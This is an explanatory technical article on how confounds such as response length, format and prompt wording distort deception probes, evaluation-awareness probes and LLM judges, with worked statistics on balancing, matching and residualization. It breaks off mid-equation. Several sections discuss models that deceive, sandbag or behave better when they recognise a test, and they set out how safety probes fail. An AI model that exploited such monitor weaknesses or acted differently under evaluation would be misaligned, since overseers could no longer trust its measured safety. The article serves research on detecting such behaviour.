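# Correcting confounded readouts from interpretability probes and model evaluations

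## Readouts, targets and confounds

Researchers and developers cannot observe a language model's honesty or helpfulness directly, so they use numbers that stand in for them, such as the output of a small classifier attached to the model's internals or the score from a second model acting as judge. A readout is a number used as a measurement of some property. That property is the target, and the part of the readout that comes from the target is the signal. Most readouts also depend on other properties, such as the length or format of a text, and these are called confounds. Correcting a readout means removing the confound's contribution and keeping the signal. Whether this can work depends on how the confound and the target are related in the data, and on what else the researcher knows about either.

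### Probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it represents each token as a vector of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on those vectors to detect a property, while the model stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed the method for image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes the usual form today as a logistic regression on the residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads and adds to) at one layer and one token. The probe computes w·h + b, where h is that vector and the weights w and offset b are learned from labelled examples. A logistic function then turns the result into a probability that the property is present.

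Deception is a popular target. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) put factual questions to four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model under system prompts that asked for either honest or deliberately false answers. Probes trained to tell the two conditions apart reached an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of at least 0.998 at every size. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

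These probes score very well, but training can pick out any difference between the two labelled sets, whether or not it has to do with deception. In 29 to 41% of Kumar's "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite instructions to deceive. The probe separated these failed lies from honest answers as well as it separated the successful ones (0.999 against 0.998 in the 4-billion-parameter model). Kumar concludes that the probe detects the deceptive prompt regime, which could be an intention to deceive or just the prompt itself.

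Style was a problem too. When the largest model had to answer like a pirate, a poet or one of six other characters, the probe's mean AUROC fell to 0.485, about chance. A probe at another layer of the same model kept a mean above 0.9 on the same eight styles, with no extra training data. Both had scored above 0.99 on clean data, so nobody could have told from those scores which one would fail. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence behind some misalignment research, found a related failure in ready-made deception probes, which often flagged honest sarcasm and also flagged models that were only reciting or translating someone else's deceptive line.

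A probe can also do well by learning the task itself. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* shows how a probe for parts of speech can memorise which words are usually nouns, even if the model's representation doesn't encode that distinction. To check for this, it proposes giving every word a random label and measuring how well the same probe learns those labels. Belinkov (2021) adds in *Probing Classifiers* that even a sound probe shows only that activations correlate with a property, not that the model uses it.

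### Judges and reward models

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to evaluate text. It may compare two answers or grade a single one, with or without a reference solution. A reward model also evaluates text, but it is trained on people's preferences between answers. It scores each response on its own, as *JudgeBench* (2024) notes, and the response with the higher score counts as the preferred one. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to tune a model to produce answers that score well.

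Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. They also took 23 answers containing a list and padded each by inserting a rephrased copy of the list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. High agreement with people doesn't rule out a length bias, because a judge that favors longer answers will agree with people most of the time if longer answers are usually better.

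The effect of answer length on a leaderboard can be large. AlpacaEval has a GPT-4 judge compare a model's answers with a baseline's on 805 instructions. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised one model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% just by asking it for detailed answers instead of concise ones. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) showed a strong correlation between reward-model score and length across 4,000 outputs. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward with length alone and reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF.

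Those judges are old now, and the newer evidence is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of 80 questions, and measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all of them, though it warns against generalising from one rubric. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that also read images are more vulnerable to verbosity than to the order of the answers. The appearance of rigour can also sway a model's judgement. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) asked six models which of four disagreeing sources was the most credible. The models picked the lone dissenter in 7 to 36% of trials when it made a bare claim, but in 76 to 100% when it described a proper method, even though it reported impossible statistics.

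### A linear model of a readout

One equation captures the common structure of these cases:

S = T + βC + e

S is the readout, T the target and C the confound. T and C are both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, ρ (rho) is the correlation between them, and e is noise unrelated to either. The units of S are chosen so that its response to T is 1, and the coefficient β is how strongly S responds to C relative to T.

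The running example is an invented deception probe whose score also rises with response length. T is how deceptive a response is and C is how long it is. With β = 0.8, a response one standard deviation longer than average scores 0.8 higher than an equally deceptive response of average length.

How well does S track T? The correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, comes out as

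corr(S, T) = (1 + βρ) / √(1 + β² + 2βρ + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With ρ = 0 and no noise this is 1/√1.64, or 0.78. Length then accounts for 0.64/1.64, or 39%, of the variance in the readout.

AUROC needs a yes-or-no target, so let half the responses be deceptive (T = 1) and half honest (T = −1), with lengths normally distributed and equally spread within each half. The same probe then gives quite different results depending on how length and deception happen to be related:

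| ρ in the data | Correlation of S with T | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| −0.5 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

The probe is the same in each row. A researcher who validated it on the first kind of data would report a near-perfect detector, partly because the confound improved its measured performance.

AUROC also averages over every alarm threshold, while a monitor in use has a single, usually strict one. A probe for falsification in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the positive cases when its threshold was set to allow false alarms on 1% of neutral turns.

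The linear form is a simplification. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) criticises earlier corrections for assuming that reward rises linearly with length, and fits a curve instead. The linear form is still useful because most of the difficulties with correction already appear in it.

### Two different harms

Suppose first that length and deception are unrelated. Length can still make a single readout misleading. An honest response (T = −1) that is two standard deviations longer than average scores −1 + 1.6 = 0.6, while a deceptive one (T = 1) that is one standard deviation shorter than average scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the honest response appears more deceptive. But if two models' responses have the same average length, the difference between their mean readouts over many responses is the difference in how deceptive they are. The confound behaves like extra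 noise here, so collecting more data helps a researcher who only wants averages, but not a monitor that has to decide about one response.

The second harm, which more data does not reduce, arises when the confound is related to the target or to whatever the researcher is comparing. The difference between two models' mean readouts is the difference in their mean T plus 0.8 times the difference in their mean C. If the models are equally deceptive but one writes responses a standard deviation longer, their mean readouts differ by 0.8. If one model is 0.8 more deceptive but writes responses a standard deviation shorter, the two terms cancel and the mean readouts are equal.

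When ρ = 1, the two properties coincide and the readout is just 1.8T, so an AUROC of 1 does not show which property the probe picks up. Real data can come close to this. On one data set in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), the deception label almost exactly matched the condition that generated the response, and the paper warns that scores there cannot distinguish recognising deception from recognising the condition.

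### When length is not a confound

It would be tempting to conclude that a researcher should always remove the influence of length. That depends on how length comes to be connected with the target and the readout, and there are at least four possibilities (arrows run from cause to effect):

```
confound:     T → S ← C
mediator:     T → C → S    (alongside T → S)
collider:     T → K ← C
component:    C is part of T, and T → S
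```

In the first case, length affects the readout through a path that doesn't involve deception. Length may also be correlated with deception because of an outside cause, such as a system prompt with instructions both to lie and to adopt a chatty persona. It is therefore right to remove the effect of length from the readout.

A mediator is a step through which the target affects the readout. For example, lying may make responses longer because a cover story takes extra sentences. If ρ = 0.5 arises in this way, one more unit of deception raises the readout by 1.4, of which 0.4 comes through length, so removing length discards real signal. The outside cause and the cover story can produce exactly the same correlations among S, T and C, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires knowledge of how the responses came about, or an experiment that changes length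 alone.

Sometimes people remove a mediator on purpose. Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable mediator" between a model's identity and the judge's verdict, because they want to know what the verdict would be at equal length. This is a decision about what the leaderboard should measure, and a user who values thoroughness could reasonably decide otherwise.

A collider (K in the diagram) is a common effect of the target and the confound, and controlling for it at all can introduce bias. The readout is itself a collider. Suppose length and deception are unrelated, and a team sends only the top-scoring tenth of responses to human reviewers. A response can score that high because it is deceptive or because it is long, so the long responses in the selected group tend to be less deceptive. If both properties are normally distributed, their correlation is about −0.70 in the reviewed sample,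 compared with zero in the full data. A team that estimated the confound from its flagged cases would therefore be badly wrong.

Finally, length can be part of the target. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on two kinds of answer pairs. In the first kind, the longer answer only added filler, so length was a confound. Three judges leaned towards the longer answer, one leaned towards the shorter, and one was roughly neutral. In the second kind, the shorter answer had been cut off and the longer one was complete. All five judges correctly preferred the complete answer, with accuracies from 0.88 to 1.00. A correction that subtracted a fixed amount per word would improve some verdicts on the first kind and damage correct verdicts on the second.

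### Ground truth and its substitutes

A researcher needs information from outside the readout to tell these cases apart. Ground truth is a value obtained independently of the readout and its source, and it matters which quantity that value is ground truth for.

Ground truth for the target is whether the response was deceptive, which the label in a data set may not establish. Kumar's labels recorded which prompt the model had received, and only a separate check of the answers showed how many of the "lies" were true.

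When the confound is response length, a tokenizer can measure it directly. *Rift* (2026) used token counts to check its measure of deception, which depends on the rank of the model's activations (roughly, how many independent directions they fill). Rank rises with the number of tokens, and the lie prompts were longer than the honest ones. Padding the honest prompts to equal length reduced the ratio between the two conditions from 1.49 to 1.33, removing about a third of the excess over 1, and the measure still separated all 20 pairs. *Rift* attributes the remaining gap to deception, but the token counts only rule out length as the cause. Any other difference between the honest and lie prompts could still be responsible.

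Length can be measured by counting tokens, but there is no comparable count for sarcasm or for how much a prompt feels like a test question. When a confound can't be measured separately, researchers sometimes use a co-located proxy, which is a stand-in taken from the same source as the readout, such as the same activations or the same judge. In *Confidently Deceptive*, the largest component of a response's averaged activations tracks its length, so that component could serve as a proxy for length even without a token count. *Telling FIBS* takes a second reading from the probe itself. It scores the same context once with the answer "Yes." filled in and once with "No.", then subtracts one score from the other to cancel whatever the context contributes to both.

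A proxy of this kind is easy to obtain and often the only one available. But it isn't ground truth, because it comes from the same source as the readout and may contain some of the target (leakage). If it does, subtracting it removes signal along with the confound.

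## Removing the confound by design: matched prompts and edited inputs

A researcher who can choose the inputs can remove a confound in advance instead of estimating its contribution afterwards. If long responses are as common among the honest examples as among the deceptive ones, length affects both groups equally and drops out of the comparison. This approach needs no proxy for the confound, so leakage isn't a concern. However, it requires inputs that differ in the confound but not in the target, which can be hard to find or write.

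### Balancing, matching and editing

Take the running example, a deception probe with the readout T + 0.8C, and leave out the noise. Suppose every response is either deceptive or honest (T = 1 or −1) and either long or short (C = 1 or −1). That gives four kinds of response, with these readouts:

| | Long (C = 1) | Short (C = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive (T = 1) | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Honest (T = −1) | −0.2 | −1.8 |

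If every deceptive response in a data set is long and every honest one is short, the data contain only two of these four cells. The two groups differ by 3.6, and 1.6 of that comes from length.

Now suppose the researcher collects equal numbers of all four kinds, which is called a 2×2 design. Deceptive responses then average 1.0 and honest ones −1.0. The difference of 2 is exactly the signal, because half of each group is long and half is short. In the linear model, this design sets ρ to zero, so the researcher doesn't need to estimate β. The table still provides an estimate, since long responses average 0.8 and short ones −0.8.

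The cancellation only requires that extra length add the same amount to the readout for a deceptive response as for an honest one, and the relationship between length and readout need not be linear. The four cells show whether this requirement is met, and here length adds 1.6 in both rows.

However, balancing the inputs does not change the probe, so a monitor that has to judge single responses does not improve until the researcher retrains the probe on balanced data.

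Matching is an alternative when some cells are rare. The researcher pairs each deceptive response with an honest one of the same length and drops the responses that have no partner. More responses are dropped as the correlation rises. With normally distributed lengths, perfect matching in the running example keeps about 56% of the responses when ρ = 0.5, but only 4% when ρ = 0.9. If the confound coincides completely with the label, as when every positive example comes from a model in reasoning mode, no responses remain. Matching also makes the sample less typical. At ρ = 0.5, the remaining deceptive responses are on average half a standard deviation shorter than deceptive responses in general.

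A paired edit avoids this loss by creating the missing match. For example, a researcher can change the length of a response without changing how deceptive it is, then compare the two readouts. Researchers can also change only the comments in a program, or give a judge two renderings of the same answer. The crudest edit is to delete the text that carries the confound from every input.

### Probes for evaluation awareness

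Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, safety evaluations will overstate how safe it is in deployment. Asking the model whether it is being tested may put the idea in its context, so researchers have looked for the distinction in its activations instead.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. For their preferred probe, they took 203 direct questions, such as whether the model was aware of being evaluated, and filled in the answer to each once as "yes" and once as "no". They used the average difference in activations between the two versions as the probe's direction, and scored new prompts by how far the prompts' activations lay along it.

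On 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which mixes test items with requests from real users, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone gave 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598, and a random direction 0.517. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation rather than spurious correlations. They also applied it to four sets of prompts for testing deception. It classified 100% of an insider-trading set as test-like, 94.2% of a set on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), 80.6% of a role-playing set and 37.0% of a set called AI Liar. If the probe measures evaluation awareness, many deception tests look artificial to the model.

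The comparison with length and special characters only covers those two confounds. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a simple classifier on the words in each SAD prompt, without using any language model's activations, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993. The classifier associated words like "choice" with tests and words like "write" and "me" with real users. Noël notes that comparing it with the probe is unfair, because the classifier was trained on SAD's own labels and the probe was not. But the result still makes a high score on SAD weak evidence, because a probe that only responded to the wording of multiple-choice questions could also score well.

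Noël also tested how well a meaningless direction can score. Archit Manek had released probe directions for four Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, built from the same kind of yes-or-no questions. Noël randomly flipped the sign of each question's contribution, which destroys the difference between "yes" and "no" but keeps the rest of the procedure, including the choice of the best layer. The scrambled directions' AUROCs were 70 to 116% as far from 0.5 as the published ones. These models are much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter model that scored 0.816, so the result doesn't show that its score is spurious. It does show that a random direction at one fixed layer is too lenient a control, since Nguyen and colleagues had picked the best of 80 layers on SAD itself.

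### Separating format from context

The most direct test of the format explanation is a 2×2 design. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) crossed the context of a prompt (evaluation or deployment) with its format (a rigid test template or free text). The four cells were:

- questions from three benchmarks, MMLU, ARC and GSM8K (evaluation, test format)
- the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations (evaluation, free text)
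- first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT (deployment, free text)
- ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as test questions (deployment, test format)

The rewritten messages come from a format transplant, a paired edit that moves the content of one prompt into the layout of another. DeepSeek-V3 was told to preserve the user's task and avoid mentioning an evaluation.

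Devbunova trained logistic-regression probes on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One probe saw only benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT messages, a single contrast in which format and context coincide. The other saw all four cells. This is how often each probe, at layer 24, classified prompts as evaluation:

| Prompts | Label | Probe trained on two cells | Probe trained on four cells |
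|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual dialogue openings | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages rewritten as test questions | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The two-cell probe was almost perfect on the kinds of data it was trained on. It got nearly everything wrong on the other two kinds, where its predictions followed the format. The pattern was almost the same at every layer reported, from 8 to 31.

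Neither prompt length nor writing style explains the two-cell probe's success in training. Benchmark questions were originally much longer than ShareGPT messages, with medians of 248 and 113 characters, so Devbunova sorted prompts into 30 length bins and drew equal numbers from each, which left 1,076 prompts per group. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote ShareGPT messages in an academic tone without changing their layout, the probe classified about 0% of them as evaluation. Some rewritten questions came with an answer already filled in, which hid part of the effect. Removing these answers raised the share that the probe classified as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%.

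This is good evidence that a probe trained to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages tracks benchmark structure. It isn't evidence that models lack evaluation awareness, and Devbunova doesn't claim that it is. The experiments cover only linear probes on one 8-billion-parameter model. They also don't test the probe of Nguyen and colleagues, which was built from yes-or-no answers rather than a contrast between benchmarks and chat.

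Devbunova's further claim, that the four-cell probe learned the underlying concept of evaluation context, has much weaker support. All of the deployment prompts and none of the evaluation prompts came from ShareGPT, so the probe may have learned to recognise typical ShareGPT topics. The reported accuracy can't rule this out because the test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts. When Devbunova ran the probe on 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, it classified all of them as deployment. Those are also evaluation prompts, so a probe for evaluation context should have flagged at least some of them.

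### Which property a probe learns when two coincide

When format and context coincide in training, either one separates the examples. A small calculation gives a likely reason the probe followed format and shows how much the missing cells matter.

Suppose that deception shifts a response's activations by a vector Tu and length shifts them by Cv. Let a and b be the sizes of u and v, and assume for now that u and v are at right angles. The probe's direction is half the difference between the average activations of the two classes. We can test which property the probe tracks by comparing its scores on a short deceptive response and a long honest one. It tracks deception if the deceptive response scores higher, and length if the honest one does.

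| Cells in the training data | Probe direction | Score of short deceptive minus long honest | With a = 1, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long deceptive, short honest | u + v | 2a² − 2b² | −2.5 |
| The same, plus short deceptive | u + v/2 | 2a² − b² | −0.25 |
| All four, in equal numbers | u | 2a² | 2 |

With only the two cells where the two properties coincide (the diagonal of the 2×2 grid), the probe tracks whichever property moves the activations more, regardless of which one the researcher meant to measure. Adding a third cell helps, but it still fails if the confound moves the activations enough, as in the example. With all four cells, the gap is positive however strong the confound is.

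The calculation suggests that a probe could easily learn a superficial property instead of a safety-relevant one when the training data allow either. Many probes average activations over all the tokens of a text. A property that marks every word, such as the language of the text or writing in capitals, is likely to move that average a lot, while a single false sentence in a long and otherwise accurate answer may hardly move it.

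With all four cells, a probe can still respond to length, because u and v may not be at right angles. If they aren't, a probe with direction u has a β of u·v divided by a². With a = 1 and u·v = 0.8, β is 0.8, as in the running example, even though the training data are perfectly balanced. Logistic regression can often reduce this response to length by finding a direction less aligned with v, but only if length varies in the training data.

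This weakens a common defence of evaluation-awareness probes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) took its direction from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair share a task, but one is framed as coming from a real user and the other from an AI evaluator. The paper tested the direction on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using 100 real requests from WildChat and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the direction had an AUROC above 0.7 in every model.

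Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark prompts and the WildChat requests differ in topic, style and length. They argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate the probe, because each training pair holds style and content fixed. But holding style fixed in training only keeps it from helping to define the probe's direction. If that direction overlaps with the one for format, the probe will still respond to format when the test data vary in it, as theirs do.

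Their control for the classification result, a comparison with random directions, doesn't address this. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into one of 0.3, so random directions average about 0.5 however much the two sets of prompts differ in format. One of their results also points to differences between the data sets. In the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, averaging the probe's score over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 on MASK in the middle layers. The orientation that worked for two other benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, was backwards for MASK, which shouldn't happen if the direction represented being tested.

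The study does not control for format where it matters. One fix would be to test the same direction on a 2×2 prompt set like Devbunova's, preferably with evaluation and deployment prompts from the same sources.

### Deleting the evidence from the text

Prompts and responses often contain text that reveals the property a probe is supposed to detect. For example, a system prompt may tell the model to underperform, and the model may then write in its reasoning that it will give a wrong answer. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested how much probes depend on such text in three settings: sandbagging, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and bias. When the paper filtered out the tokens that gave textual evidence of the behaviour, such as system prompts or chain-of-thought reasoning, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. It notes that such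 filtering is already standard when researchers evaluate monitors that read a model's output.

Deletion might hurt a probe just by making its inputs unusual. The study therefore added a second test with model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a particular behaviour in order to study it. These model organisms produced the behaviour without putting it into words. For sandbagging, the probes' AUROC was 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation but 0.51, close to chance, on the model organisms. For bias, it was 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation and 0.58 on the model organisms.

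There is a strong case for treating the deleted text as a confound rather than legitimate evidence when it is an instruction in the system prompt. The experimenters used the instruction to produce the behaviour, and a model that sandbags without being told to will have no such instruction in its prompt. A probe that responds to the instruction would therefore perform well in the experiment but fail in real use.

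The model's own reasoning is a harder case. If a model decides to underperform and writes that down, the statement is a consequence of the target. That makes it a mediator, and the probe's response to it is part of the signal. To measure how well a monitor performs on models that reason in plain text, evaluators should leave such statements in. The filtered score measures what the probe adds to simply reading the text. I think this is usually more important for a probe, because the main reason to look inside a model is to catch what it doesn't write down.

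Deletion also has two forms. A researcher can remove tokens from the model's input, or leave the input unchanged and ignore the activations at those tokens. The second form leaves some of the evidence in place, because the activations at later tokens depend on earlier tokens. A probe that does well after this filtering may therefore still rely on the ignored text.

The model organisms are also limited because training a model to sandbag may produce the behaviour through a different internal mechanism than telling it to sandbag. An AUROC of 0.51 shows that these probes found no trace of the behaviour, but a different probe might find one.

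*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger fall for probes that detect malicious requests. Deleting the most predictive words lowered their AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper interprets this as heavy reliance on keywords, which is plausible, but a probe that had merely lost everything it relied on would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probe ranked the benign request as more malicious in over 90% of pairs. The edited requests must therefore still have differed in something the probe responded to, but in the opposite direction. The deletion may have introduced a new confound while removing the old one.

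The same paper also uses a cleaner design, with pairs of benign and malicious requests that share vocabulary but differ in intent. Standard probes showed further weaknesses on these pairs. Training on contrasting pairs substantially improved the results, but only in a preliminary pilot.

### Where designed corrections fail

The most serious problem with edits is that they can change the target. For example, when DeepSeek-V3 turns a user's request for help into a question with four options labelled A to D, Devbunova still labels it "deployment" because the content came from a real user. But the model only has the text, and real users rarely write like that, so a careful human reader would probably guess that it came from a test. On this view, many of the 94.5% "false positives" are reasonable classifications, and format is part of the evidence for being in a test.

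Models cite format as a reason for classifying a prompt as evaluation or deployment. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with up to about 14 billion parameters to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. In models below 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the stated reasons. Towards 12 billion parameters, their share fell to about 60%, while recognising a known benchmark or reasoning about the prompt's purpose rose to about 35%. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that stated reasons may not reflect what a model computes. Their prompts also came from SAD and from a comparison of GSM8K with WildChat, where format does separate the two classes.

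Whether to remove format therefore depends on the claim. Researchers should leave format in if they want to know whether a model will treat a prompt as a test, but they must control for it to show that the model has a concept of evaluation beyond benchmark format.

Singh and Chaudhary also tried editing prompts to make them seem less like tests. They had a language model replace phrases associated with evaluation with phrases associated with deployment. On 200 prompts that the models had confidently classified as evaluation, this changed 48.2% of the verdicts on average. The edit may be useful for making tests look realistic, but 48.2% is too high as a measure of how much the original verdicts depended on format, because the edit added evidence for deployment as well as removing evidence for evaluation.

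The other serious problem is that a design only controls the confounds the researcher thought of. Noël wrote six ways of framing a prompt as an evaluation and six ways of framing it as real use, and put identical task text into all 36 combinations, so the task can't explain any difference between the resulting probe directions. But the directions still depended heavily on the exact wording of the framing. Two directions built from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction), while two built from different framings had a cosine of only 0.37.

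The choice of wording alone could determine whether evaluation awareness, as measured by such probes, appeared to rise or fall with model size, a question on which researchers have disagreed. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the score rose with size for 21 of the 36 combinations and fell for 15, with correlations from −0.99 to +0.94. For at least two of the 36, there was practically no trend.

Adding more tasks barely helps, because every task carries the same framing. Noël measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects consistent differences between models. With one framing and one sample of tasks, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited tasks would raise it to only 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. These figures come from only four models, and they varied considerably when Noël repeated the experiment on two other model families. Framing still mattered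 more than the choice of tasks in all three families. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably would take about nine framings, assuming the models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

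## Regression adjustment and what it subtracts

Researchers often can't balance or edit the inputs because the data already exist, as with the votes behind a leaderboard. If they have measured the confound, they can estimate how much it contributes to each readout and subtract that amount. They usually do this with regression, which, unlike matching, keeps every item. But the most obvious regression subtracts the wrong amount whenever the confound and the target are correlated, even if they measured the confound perfectly.

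### Residualization step by step

Residualization means predicting the readout from the confound and keeping what the prediction misses. For the deception probe whose score rises with response length, it works like this:

1. Record the readout S and the length C of every response.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts S from C. Its slope is the average change in the readout per unit of length.
3. Use the line to compute a fitted value for each response, which is the typical readout at that length.
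4. Subtract the fitted value from the readout. The remainder, or residual, is the corrected readout.

With β = 0.8 as before, no noise, and a correlation ρ of 0.6 between length and deception, the slope in step 2 is 1.4. A response that is somewhat deceptive (T = 0.5) and one standard deviation longer than average has a readout of 1.3 and a fitted value of 1.4, so its residual is −0.1. A more honest response (T = −0.5) that is one standard deviation shorter than average has a readout of −1.3 and a fitted value of −1.4, so its residual is 0.1. The raw readouts ranked the two responses correctly, and the correction reversed their order.

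Suppose a linear regression predicts an outcome from two variables, and we want the coefficient of the first variable with the second held fixed. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, a standard result, shows that we can get exactly the same coefficient another way. We first remove from the outcome everything that the second variable predicts, and do the same to the first variable. We then regress what is left of the outcome on what is left of the first variable.

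In the running example, removing length from either the readout or deception leaves T − ρC. Regressing one residual on the other gives a coefficient of 1, the readout's true response to deception, so the adjustment works if the researcher applies it to both variables. Residualization applies it only to the readout. The result measures only the part of deception that length can't predict, so treating it as a measure of deception itself is a mistake. Regressing it on the unadjusted T gives 1 − ρ², or 0.64, instead of 1.

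A regression can also remove signal by fitting the data too closely. If a researcher regresses 200 readouts on 100 irrelevant features, the fitted values will account for about half of the variance on average, and subtracting them will remove about half of the signal's variance too. Cross-fitting prevents this by correcting each readout with a regression fitted to other responses. The researcher splits the responses into, say, five folds, fits the regression on four, and subtracts its predictions from the readouts in the fifth, repeating this until every fold has been corrected. Irrelevant features then add noise but can't remove the signal. Responses to the same prompt should go into the same fold, because otherwise the regression may be fitted to near-copies of the responses it corrects.

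Cross-fitting is useful when the regression has many features or a flexible shape. With length as the only feature and thousands of responses, it makes almost no difference. It also can't fix a slope that is wrong for another reason. At ρ = 0.6, all five regressions would have a slope close to 1.4.

### The coefficient decides the outcome

The slope from regressing S on C alone is the covariance of S and C divided by the variance of C, which is 1. Because S = T + βC and the covariance of T and C is ρ, the slope is β + ρ. Subtracting the fitted part leaves

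T + βC − (β + ρ)C = T − ρC

This residual has variance 1 − ρ², and its covariance with T is also 1 − ρ², so its correlation with T is √(1 − ρ²). The raw readout's correlation with T is (1 + βρ) / √(1 + β² + 2βρ). Setting the two equal, squaring and rearranging gives

(β + ρ)(2βρ² + ρ − β) = 0

For positive β and ρ, only the second bracket can be zero. With β = 0.8, this happens at ρ ≈ 0.46. Below that value residualization improves the readout, and above it residualization makes the readout worse. The last column shows what happens if the researcher subtracts 0.8C instead:

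| ρ | Slope of S on C alone | Correlation with T: raw readout | After subtracting that slope | After subtracting β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A negative correlation leads to under-correction. At ρ = −0.5, the slope is only 0.3, and the residual still contains 0.5C. The adjustment does improve the readout, raising its correlation with T from 0.65 to 0.87.

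The crossing point depends on how strong the confound is. If β is only 0.3, residualization starts to do harm at ρ ≈ 0.26, so it is riskiest when there is little to correct. A stronger confound raises the crossing point, but never above 0.71, because even a readout that consisted almost entirely of length would correlate with deception at ρ. Once ρ exceeds 0.71, that is higher than √(1 − ρ²), the correlation after residualization.

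Noise lowers the crossing point, from 0.46 to about 0.22 when the noise has as much variance as the target. With that much noise, even subtracting the correct amount can reduce the correlation with T. At ρ = 0.4, the raw readout has a correlation of 0.73, while the correctly adjusted readout, which is T plus noise, has 0.71. The raw readout does better because length contains some information about deception in these data, which helps when the readout is noisy. On data where length and deception are unrelated, the raw readout's correlation falls to 0.62 and the corrected one's stays at 0.71.

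There are two ways to obtain β itself. One is to regress S on both T and C. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the coefficient of length then depends only on C − ρT, the variation in length that deception doesn't predict, so it is 0.8 at every ρ in the table. This requires ground truth for the target, at least on a sample of responses. The other way is to use paired edits, where each extra standard deviation of length raises the readout by 0.8 regardless of how length and deception are related in the original data.

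Knowing the confound exactly is therefore not enough. A researcher with perfect token counts for a million responses, and no labels or edits, can learn that the slope is 1.4 but can't tell from scores and lengths alone how much of that is bias.

Residualization makes the corrected readout uncorrelated with length on the data used to fit the line, whether or not it has removed signal, so checking for that correlation can't show whether signal was lost. If deceptive responses do tend to be longer, a perfect readout of deception should be correlated with length.

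### Comparing models rather than single responses

Leaderboards compare models' average scores, which allows for a better regression. Let T now be the quality of an answer and S a judge's score for it. The researcher can regress S on length and an indicator for each model, so that every model gets its own adjusted score. The coefficient of length then depends only on how scores vary with length among the same model's answers, so it is no longer inflated when the best models write the longest answers.

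The final condition is that a model's longer answers must not be better than its shorter ones. If quality rises by κ per unit of length within one model's answers, the coefficient of length is β + κ, and a model with average quality μ and average length ν gets an adjusted score of μ − κν.

For example, suppose one model is 0.5 better than another and writes answers that are one standard deviation longer. With β = 0.8, the raw difference between them is 1.3. If κ is zero, the adjusted difference is the correct 0.5. It falls to 0.2 if κ is 0.3, and to zero if κ is 0.5, which makes the two models look equally good. κ could also be negative, for instance if models ramble on questions they can't answer. The adjustment would then leave some of the length bias in place.

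### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues built a correction of this kind for AlpacaEval in 2024. They used a logistic regression to model the probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer to the baseline's. The log-odds are a sum of three terms:

(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ

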